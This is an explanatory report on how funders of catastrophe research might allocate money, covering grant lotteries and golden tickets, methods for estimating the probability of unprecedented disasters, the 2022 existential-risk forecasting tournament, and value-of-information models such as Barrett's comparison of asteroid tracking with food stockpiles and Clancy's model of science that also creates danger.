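A funder of research on catastrophes would also have to decide at what stage to hold the lottery. In the invented example of proposals A and B, A would avert 1,000 expected deaths a year and B only 2. A coin toss between them would avert 501 on average, about half as many as choosing A. A lottery makes more sense among proposals that address hazards of similar size and differ only in ways reviewers can't judge. Reviewers must also screen out research that could itself cause a disaster, so a lottery still depends on them for the decision where a mistake would do the most harm.

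### Golden tickets and runners-up

A "golden ticket" takes the opposite approach by letting one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal, whatever the others think. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a single golden ticket since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. Supporters believe that averaging scores leads funders to reject unusual proposals that one expert rightly rates highly.

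Testing this requires data on rejected work, which the citation studies of grants left out. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang's sample was 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020 because the scoring scale was different that year.

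Wang then supposed that the conference had some extra places each year and compared ways of filling them from the rejected papers. One was to take the papers with the best mean scores. Another was to imitate a golden ticket by looking for a large gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores. If one paper scores 8, 4, 3 and another 6, 5, 4, where higher is better, both average 5, but the first has a gap of 4 and the second a gap of 1, so the first has a much stronger lone supporter. Wang adjusted the gap for the mean score and the number of reviewers, to isolate any effect a lone supporter might have.

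Success meant a high citation percentile, which is a paper's rank among that year's submissions by citations over about two years. The table shows the results when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted each year. Each gain is relative to a lottery among all the rejected papers.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain in citation percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
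| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The runners-up beat the lone supporters' choices by 7.75 points, with an interval of 4.35 to 11.09. This comparison is a little unfair to golden tickets, because the adjustment removed most of what the mean score could contribute to the lone-supporter rule, whereas a real ticket holder could take the mean into account. The comparison with the lottery is more informative. The lone-supporter rule did not beat random choice, as it should have if lone supporters knew something that the average score didn't reflect.

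A second test supported the same conclusion. Wang paired rejected papers with the same mean score, year and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the favoured paper ranked only 0.17 points higher, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76.

In the table, picking runners-up by score beat random choice, but this result may not apply to partial lotteries. Wang's lottery included the worst papers, which a funder would screen out before a draw.

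Real grants provide some supporting evidence. Wang cites a study of a brief period when stimulus money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that had missed its usual funding cutoff. These projects had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 that had met it. Wang also cites research on ARPA-E, a US energy agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss of short-term performance, so individual discretion may work better than the conference scores suggest.

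None of these studies or trials singles out research on catastrophes. The conference is about machine learning, so some of the papers may concern AI safety, but Wang didn't analyse those separately. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The reviewers also had no real tickets to use, and a reviewer with only one might use it more carefully than they would give a high score.

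Citation percentiles are a poor measure of the rare successes that golden tickets are meant to find. Because percentiles stop at 100, a paper that transformed its field could rank only slightly above one that was very good. A funder who expects most of the benefit to come from a few exceptional projects therefore has more reason to try golden tickets than Wang's averages suggest. Villum Fonden's records could provide a better test, as Wang proposes, because its reviewers have used real tickets since 2017. A funder of research on catastrophes could run a similar trial by splitting its spare money between ticket holders' choices and runners-up. It would have to judge the results by something other than citations, such as whether a laboratory or government changed what it did.

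## How is the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe estimated?

A funder with several sound proposals needs a probability for each catastrophe they address. In the example of the two proposals, this probability mattered far more than the reviewers' opinions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of such catastrophes, covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some came from counting past events, as researchers can do for asteroids. Others came from asking for people's opinions, and every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

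### Asteroids and other hazards with a record

Craters on the Earth and the Moon record impacts over very long periods, and geologists can date them to work out how often asteroids of a given size have struck. Astronomers use sky surveys, a largely separate source of evidence, to count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and check the known ones individually. Ord and colleagues describe how astronomers combine a theory of gravity with observations of an asteroid's position, velocity and mass to build a model and calculate the chance that it will hit. If the largest known asteroids are all on safe paths, the risk for the coming century is lower than the long-run average from craters. Ord and colleagues cite a 2003 expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large impact.

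Such records still need interpreting. Beard and colleagues note that one widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and that volcanologists often consider it pessimistic.

A short record can also mislead by chance. Beard and colleagues, drawing on work by Gordon Woo, give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67% chance that 100 years of data will contain no strikes, so a modeller who counted only strikes would probably underestimate the risk. Counting near misses can improve the estimate. Suppose asteroids are equally likely to cross any part of a disc around the Earth with ten times its radius, and ignore the pull of gravity. The disc has 100 times the Earth's cross-sectional area, so about 40 asteroids should cross it in a century, and the modeller can divide the number observed by 100 to estimate strikes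 per century.

Scholars have also used near misses to study nuclear war, but they cannot use geometry to calculate what fraction of crises would have ended in war, so they have to judge how close each one came.

### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose that a kind of catastrophe has not occurred in 80 years, which is roughly how long nuclear weapons have existed. Its observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that it's impossible. Laplace's rule of succession offers a way to get a number. It starts from the assumption that every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and then adjusts for the record. After *s* events in *n* years, the probability of an event next year is:

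*(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

With no events in 80 years this is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

Statisticians also use the "rule of three" to set an upper bound on the yearly probability, *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/80, or 3.75%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If *p* were higher, the chance of 80 years without a catastrophe would be below 5%.

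Laplace's rule gives a 1/82 chance of an event happening in the next year if it hasn't happened in 80 years, even if the event is impossible. It also implies a 55% chance that the event will happen at least once in the next century. Much of that pessimism comes from the rule's starting assumption that a yearly risk above 50% is as plausible as one below it.

A different problem with the rule of three is that people mistake the bound for an estimate. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised physicists for something similar. Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, two teams considered whether it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are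 not disappearing at any significant rate. One team used the survival of stars to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this bound of 2 in 100 million per ten-year run allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious bound, based on the Moon, allowed for 60,000. The true risk might have been zero, and that team thought theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster, but the bounds were too loose to establish that. The team that studied the stars had also written that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, which is 50 million ten-year runs, their bound allows for one expected destruction of the Earth. If a funder multiplies a bound like this by the harm, the result is the most that a project could be worth, which may be far more than its expected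 value.

Both rules also assume that the yearly probability has stayed the same. This is false for engineered pandemics and AI accidents, because nobody could have caused either for most of the past 80 years. If the dangerous capability is only three years old, only three years without a catastrophe count. Laplace's rule then gives 1/5, and the 95% upper bound is a yearly risk of 63%, so the relevant record rules out very little. Technology and social change can also raise and lower a risk at the same time. Beard and colleagues cite one researcher who stresses that laboratory safety has improved, and another who warns that air travel, crowded cities and factory farms may have made biological catastrophes more likely.

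### Do survivors see a biased record?

People looking back at history will never find a disaster that killed everyone, however likely such disasters were. Some researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow and argue that it makes the past look safer than it was. Beard and colleagues consider it a problem for historical estimates and say that most such estimates ignore it.

Suppose humanity has survived ten centuries, and the risk of extinction in each was either 0.1% or 50%. The chance of surviving all ten is 99% at the lower risk and about 0.1% at the higher, so survival seems to favour the lower risk by about 1,000 to 1. People who accept the anthropic shadow argument reply that the record is no evidence for either risk, because only survivors can examine it and they would see ten centuries without extinction in both cases.

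Their opponents think this ignores the fact that anyone survived at all. If the risk had been 50% a century, almost certainly nobody would have. They compare humanity to a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and hears every shot miss. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. On this view, the bias disappears once people treat their own existence as evidence.

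More geological data won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to reason. There are similar disagreements about the "doomsday argument", which uses our place in human history to infer how long humanity will last. Beard and colleagues found that people had used versions of it to support claims ranging from a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will die out in the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will do so within a century.

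Funders can often avoid the dispute because it concerns disasters that would have left nobody to record them. A plague that killed 10% of humanity, for example, would have left many survivors to record it. The collider physicists partly avoided the dispute by studying stars, because people on Earth would have survived the destruction of a distant star and could have noticed it.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

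If a hazard has caused small disasters but no large ones, modellers can assume a mathematical relationship between an event's size and its frequency. One such relationship is a power law, under which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Beard and colleagues cite researchers who assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks killing at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. Reaching 10 million deaths takes four tenfold increases. If attacks become about 3.2 times rarer with each increase, one that large should happen about once in 1,000 years, but if they become ten times rarer, it should happen once in 100,000 years. An exponential distribution is another common choice, and one researcher used it for influenza. Its tail falls off so steeply that an attack 10,000 times the usual size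 would be practically impossible.

More than one of these curves may fit the small events, and there are no large events to show which curve is right. One geophysicist compared his own estimate for extreme solar storms with a colleague's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Large disasters may also work differently from small ones. An attack with anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person, is a poor guide to an attack with a contagious virus.

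### Event trees

An event tree splits a disaster into successive steps and multiplies their probabilities. Each probability after the first must be conditional, meaning the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. This method is useful when the whole disaster has no precedent but some of its steps do. Martin Hellman, for example, multiplied the probabilities of four events to estimate the risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war.

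When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of a long chain of steps, small errors compound quickly. Four steps with a probability of 10% each give a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, but if each should have been 20%, the correct answer is 16 times higher. According to Beard and colleagues, two teams that used the same simple model for laboratory escapes reached results that differed by a factor of more than ten million. However, calculating a range by combining the lowest values for every step, and then the highest, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the steps are unlikely to all be at their extremes together.

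Modellers can also go wrong by treating connected steps as independent. Suppose a laboratory has two safety systems that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that disables both, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 in 10,000.

Engineers use a related tool called a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to everything that could have caused it. It has "and" gates, where several things must go wrong together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. Bayesian networks extend fault trees by giving the probability of each event for every combination of its causes, so they can represent the power cut properly. They also need many more probabilities, and when evidence is scarce the modeller has to guess many of them. In their review, Beard and colleagues found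 no Bayesian network for an existential risk, though researchers had used them for catastrophes such as floods.

None of these models can include a route to disaster that the modeller didn't think of. A missing route makes the total probability too low, which is a serious worry for new technologies.

### Asking experts

When researchers lack other evidence, they ask people to estimate probabilities. Some of these estimates look like calculations. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the Los Alamos analysis of whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which contained only arguments that it wouldn't. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number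 up.

Surveys of many experts reduce the influence of one person's guess but, like review panels, can't average out a shared bias. Multiplying the median answers to separate questions can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose three experts are asked how likely superintelligent AI is, and how likely it would then be to cause extinction. Their answers are 90% and 1%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives a 25% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

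Expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to try to improve experts' estimates. In the Delphi method, experts usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Roger Cooke's method instead tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. It has outperformed simple averaging in several studies. But for unprecedented catastrophes, the test questions have to be about something else, and an expert who can predict next year's AI results may not be good at estimating the risk of extinction.

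Elicitation can produce results other than probabilities. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues report in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that their Cambridge research centre has also used it to choose the questions for field-wide research agendas, including one for biosecurity in the United Kingdom.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy's forecasts came from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the probabilities of dangers to humanity, and hoped that they would persuade each other. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as people who studied existential risk in general.

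Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and all could change their answers. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other. Finally, each group saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups, and participants could revise their answers once more. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

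The tournament's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, which could be checked fairly soon, and for persuasive explanations. Accuracy prizes are impractical for questions about 2100, because participants would have to wait decades to be paid and would never be paid if humanity went extinct. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to extinction because feedback is so slow. For distant dates, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say.

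The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means a population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
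| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Extinction from any pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI forecasts come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers, and the figures for extinction by any pathogen come from a similar summary by Bridget Williams. The figures for engineered pathogens come from Clancy.

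The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the most extreme outcomes. For an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, the experts' forecast was less than three times the superforecasters'. For extinction by any pathogen, natural or engineered, it was 84 times the superforecasters'. The second ratio is weak evidence because only seven biological experts answered the final survey, so their median is one person's answer. Participants also never debated the extinction question. The organisers feared that people would write down dangerous ideas, so they asked it only in surveys before and after the tournament.

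Williams found that the groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to a pathogen disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, although their estimates of the overall risk were far apart. She suggests that one or both groups had not reconciled their forecasts for specific routes with their overall estimates, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

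Even where participants had a historical record, they disagreed about how to use it. For natural pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity, most teams mentioned rates of 0.3 to 0.35% a year, which imply a chance of about 20 to 24% by 2100. The final medians were lower, at 3.62% for superforecasters and 8.14% for experts, apparently because participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and better public health to prevent pandemics this deadly. For biological weapons, participants disagreed about whether to count suspected or attempted attacks. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, so they started from a base rate of zero on most of these questions.

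#### Why debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

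In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, citing hastily written notes, replies that often took more than a week, and a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One thought that calls would have let people explore their disagreements in more depth. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better debate might still narrow the gap if the format was at fault, but more discussion of the same kind probably won't if Karger and colleagues are right.

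The experts may also have been more worried than most people in their fields, because the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous would explain this pattern more readily than separate knowledge of each hazard would.

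The wording of a question may also affect the estimates. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for the probability of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, produced estimates a million times lower than asking for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

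Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, didn't settle who was right either. The people who scored best gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known, while the two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

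The disagreement may matter less to funders than the table suggests. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only in the final survey, when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They presumably thought AI was underfunded relative to its risk, which is closer to what a funder needs to know than the probability alone.

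#### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but not enough to show that people could be more accurate than the trend rule.

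Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in green technology, but there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50.

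The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, so a funder can't use the results to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. More questions will have answers in 2030. Until then, a funder that wants an expected value could average the two groups' probabilities. An equal-weight average puts the risk of extinction from AI at about 1.7%, more than four times the superforecasters' figure and a little over half the experts'.

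### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put their warning about flawed arguments into a formula, which applies to a calculated probability from any method. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, either with the argument sound or with it flawed, so:

*P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)*

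The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar turns the equation into:

*P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)*

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the reader's overall probability. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

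The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions catch only some errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying.

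Ord and colleagues suggest judging a particular argument by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. In an argument about an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity, and the model might leave out the pull of other planets. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, then the whole argument has about a 98% chance of being sound.

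A mistake in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower as that it is higher. A risk estimated at one in a billion, however, could be much higher but can hardly be any lower. Correcting for possible mistakes would barely change a larger estimate, such as 10%.

Using independent arguments can reduce the risk that an estimate rests on flawed reasoning. If two arguments each give a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, and each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when both arguments are flawed, its total probability is about two in a billion. This calculation only works if the arguments don't share an assumption or a source of data.

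The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. In the example, changing that guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the total to about two in a billion, while changing it to 1 in 10 raises the total to about 1 in 10,000. The formula gives good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but it can't supply a reliable replacement.

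### Is the number worth having?

Beard and colleagues informally rated each method on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
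| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Detailed scientific models, adapted well | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

They recommend wider use of structured elicitation, particularly the Delphi method, and complain that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. Few people who published their own opinions had trained in judging probabilities, although a few hours with free tools improve most people's sense of how uncertain they are.

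Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), was more doubtful about producing numbers quickly. In a reply summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he warned that quick estimates can have hidden flaws and that decision-makers often want the analysis more than the final figure. He also thought that researchers have to trade rigour against accessibility. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but argued that the field was doing badly enough that it could easily improve on both.

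Baum's point about the analysis applies to funders too, though they still need numbers to compare an asteroid project with one on pandemics. A probability of 1 in 10,000 doesn't by itself show what a project could do about the risk, but a fault tree that produces the same figure also shows which failures lead to the disaster. A funder can then lower the estimated probability of the failure that a project would prevent and see how far the overall probability falls.

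## How is a hazard estimate turned into a value for research?

A funder who knows how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do still has to work out what a study of it would be worth. One approach, which Woods and colleagues used for HIV self-testing, is to value the study by how much it could improve a decision. The expected value of perfect information is the most a decision-maker should pay to remove all uncertainty before choosing.

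Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $100 million on a stockpile of masks or do nothing. There is a 30% chance that the next dangerous pathogen will spread through the air, in which case the masks would prevent $500 million of harm. Otherwise they would be useless. If the government buys them without further research, its expected gain is (0.3 × 500) − 100, or $50 million, which is better than doing nothing. If a perfect study first showed how the pathogen would spread, the government would buy the masks only when they were useful, for an expected gain of 0.3 × (500 − 100), or $120 million. The study is therefore worth up to $70 million.

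Real studies can give wrong answers, which lowers their value. A study with a 90% chance of being right would be worth about $51 million. One with a 60% chance would be worth nothing, because the government would do best to buy the masks whatever the result. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) explains that health economists also calculate the value of removing uncertainty about a single quantity, which helps them decide what to study, and the value of the data that a particular study would collect.

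Some researchers define "value of information" differently. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding informative questions, defines it as the expected reduction in uncertainty. By that definition, the 60% study has some value because it would slightly reduce the government's uncertainty about the pathogen. But funders of research on catastrophes care about preventing harm, and the study would not prevent any.

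### Asteroid tracking or a food stockpile?

Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) adapted the method to global catastrophes. Published estimates of the value of preventing one ranged from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett measured cost-effectiveness as the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar, which avoided putting a price on prevention.

Suppose the best measure that a government knows of costs $10 billion and cuts the annual probability by 10 in a million. Research then reveals another that costs the same and cuts it by 15 in a million. At the old rate, that much safety would have cost $15 billion, so the government could have spent up to $5 billion on the research and still got as much safety for its money. In general:

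*value of information = cost of old choice × (risk cut by new choice ÷ risk cut by old choice) − cost of new choice*

Barrett illustrated this with two measures. Tracking asteroids and deflecting dangerous ones would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. A year's food for 7 billion people, at 70 cents a day each, would cost about $1,800 billion. The food could keep people alive if dust from an impact or smoke from a nuclear war ruined harvests.

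He gave each uncertain quantity a range and ran 10,000 simulations. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 300,000 years, but astronomers had already found about 85% of the bright ones and judged them safe. That left a risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Dark comets, which telescopes may miss until they are on their way to the Earth, could strike at between zero and four times the 1-in-300,000 rate. He let both figures range from half to double. For a nuclear war on the scale of a global catastrophe, he assumed an annual probability between zero and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000. He assumed each measure would remove between 10% and 90% of any risk it worked against. Tracking worked only against bright asteroids, and food worked against all three hazards.

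| | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, with nuclear war | 40 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, without nuclear war | 40 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, with nuclear war | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, without nuclear war | 99.9% | 0.1% |

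Tracking is 20 times as cost-effective as food if the funder counts only impacts from space, but food is two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking if the funder also counts nuclear war. The ranking depends on which hazards are counted because the assumed risk from nuclear war is, on average, more than 40 times the combined risk from asteroids and comets.

Perfect information is worth $2 billion with nuclear war in scope and $400 million without it. It is worth more with nuclear war because the funder is less sure which measure is better. The $400 million is unreliable, though, because another set of random draws could give quite a different figure. Barrett writes that research can be worth paying for even if the funder ends up choosing the same measure, but this conflicts with the standard definition of the value of information. In his formula, too, good and bad surprises about an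 unchanged choice should cancel out on average, so all the value would come from cases where research changes the choice. Without nuclear war, that happens in only about ten of the 10,000 simulations, and the average gain in those would have to be about $400 billion.

Cost-effectiveness also doesn't show the difference in scale. With nuclear war in scope, the stockpile would remove about 600 times as much risk as tracking, because it is so much larger. Even when tracking is the better buy, a funder couldn't get the same protection by buying 240 tracking programmes. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough.

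He presents the inputs as illustrative and warns that they omit newer sky surveys, which had often lowered estimates of the impact risk. He also stresses that the value of perfect information is an upper limit. No study will reveal the exact probability of nuclear war, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the uncertainty a particular project would remove. Some of the costs are debatable. People could eat the stored food before it expired, so the stockpile would keep much of its value. It could also help in a pandemic, a benefit he left out.

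Which hazards to include often depends on who is choosing. NASA, the American space agency, has a programme for asteroids but is not responsible for preventing nuclear war, so it could reasonably prefer asteroid tracking. A foundation concerned with every kind of catastrophe could use the same numbers and prefer food research.

A funder can avoid this choice by counting all the hazards together. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural risk over the next century, including risks nobody has identified yet. This makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but a funder can't use a single total to choose which hazard to study. The main version of the analysis counts future lives as much as present ones, and the benefits shrink when it discounts them.

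### When science also creates danger

In the asteroid example, research could only help, but Clancy built his model for science that also creates danger. He used it to compare the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. He assumed that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year and lengthens people's lives, but also brings forward by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when biology will have advanced enough for many more people to engineer deadly viruses.

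He assumed that the benefits arrive slowly, with 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person. A virus made in one country could spread around the world in weeks or months. He also gave less weight to distant effects, because he assumed a 2% chance each year that the world would change too much for past trends to be a guide, for example because of advanced AI.

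In a simplified version, a parent cares about one child and one future grandchild. Science adds a year to the time of perils, with some extra chance, *d*, that the child will die in it. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. If the child survives, science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life, a total of 0.386%. Science is therefore worth having if 2*d* is below 0.386%, which means *d* must be below about 0.19%.

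To estimate the real *d*, Clancy used the median forecasts of engineered pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists. He adjusted them for the chance that the world would change drastically first, then looked for a jump in annual risk that would fit the forecasts for all three dates. The best fit put the jump in about 2037 or 2038. He converted pandemics into deaths by assuming that those killing 1 to 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction would kill 20%. He considered the forecasts only weak evidence that the annual risk would rise. The tournament included only 14 biosecurity specialists.

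The table shows the results of his preferred version. The value of science is the good done by an average dollar spent on it, compared with the good done by giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The last column accounts for extinction and is measured in years of the present welfare of everyone alive.

| Forecasts used | Extra annual risk of death | Value of science, ignoring extinction | Science is harmful if the future is worth more than |
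|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 69 times | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times | 19,000 years |
| Specialists | 0.0385% | 48 times | 95 years |

Excluding extinction, even the risks that specialists forecast reduce the value of science by less than a third. The benefits would disappear only if the extra risk of death reached about 0.13% a year, which is like repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every year.

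The assumptions about health matter more than the choice of forecasters. In a simpler version, a year without science permanently slows population growth. If there is no time of perils, a dollar of science in that version is worth 331 times the cash gift, nearly five times the figure in the table. Clancy prefers the lower figure because the population forecasts behind it are more realistic.

Including the risk of extinction can reverse the result. The table implies that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of present world welfare, or 11 days, if the superforecasters are right. Their forecasts imply that science adds 0.00016% a year to the risk of extinction. At that risk, the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from science if the future is worth about 19,000 years of present welfare (0.03 ÷ 0.0000016). The specialists' forecasts imply an added risk of about 0.023% a year,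 so science would be harmful even if the future were worth much less than that.

Clancy also considered ways science might be safe after all. If researchers have already published everything an attacker needs, stopping science now would not delay the danger, so more science would be beneficial however great the danger. Faster science could also shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner.

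He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right, partly because of an earlier exercise in which experts forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their forecasts added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. This is weak evidence, because even if the experts had been right, there would have been about a 1 in 4 chance of seeing one attack or none.

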